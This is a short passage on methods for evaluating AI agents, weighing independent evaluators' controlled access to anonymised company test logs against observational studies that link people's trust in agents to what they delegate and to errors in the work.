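*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) proposes a compromise in which companies anonymise their logs and give independent evaluators controlled access. These logs come from tests of agents and rarely contain personal information. Extending the proposal to customers' sessions would require stronger safeguards, and checking the logs properly would still take considerable time and money.

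Researchers could also collect the data themselves. Chiatti and colleagues only asked participants what they would delegate, but now propose observing how people delegate while they work, without interrupting them. If participants agreed to be observed for several months, researchers could ask about their trust and have experts check a sample of the finished work. Such a study would produce much less data than a company's logs, but it could link each person's trust to what they delegate and to errors in the work.
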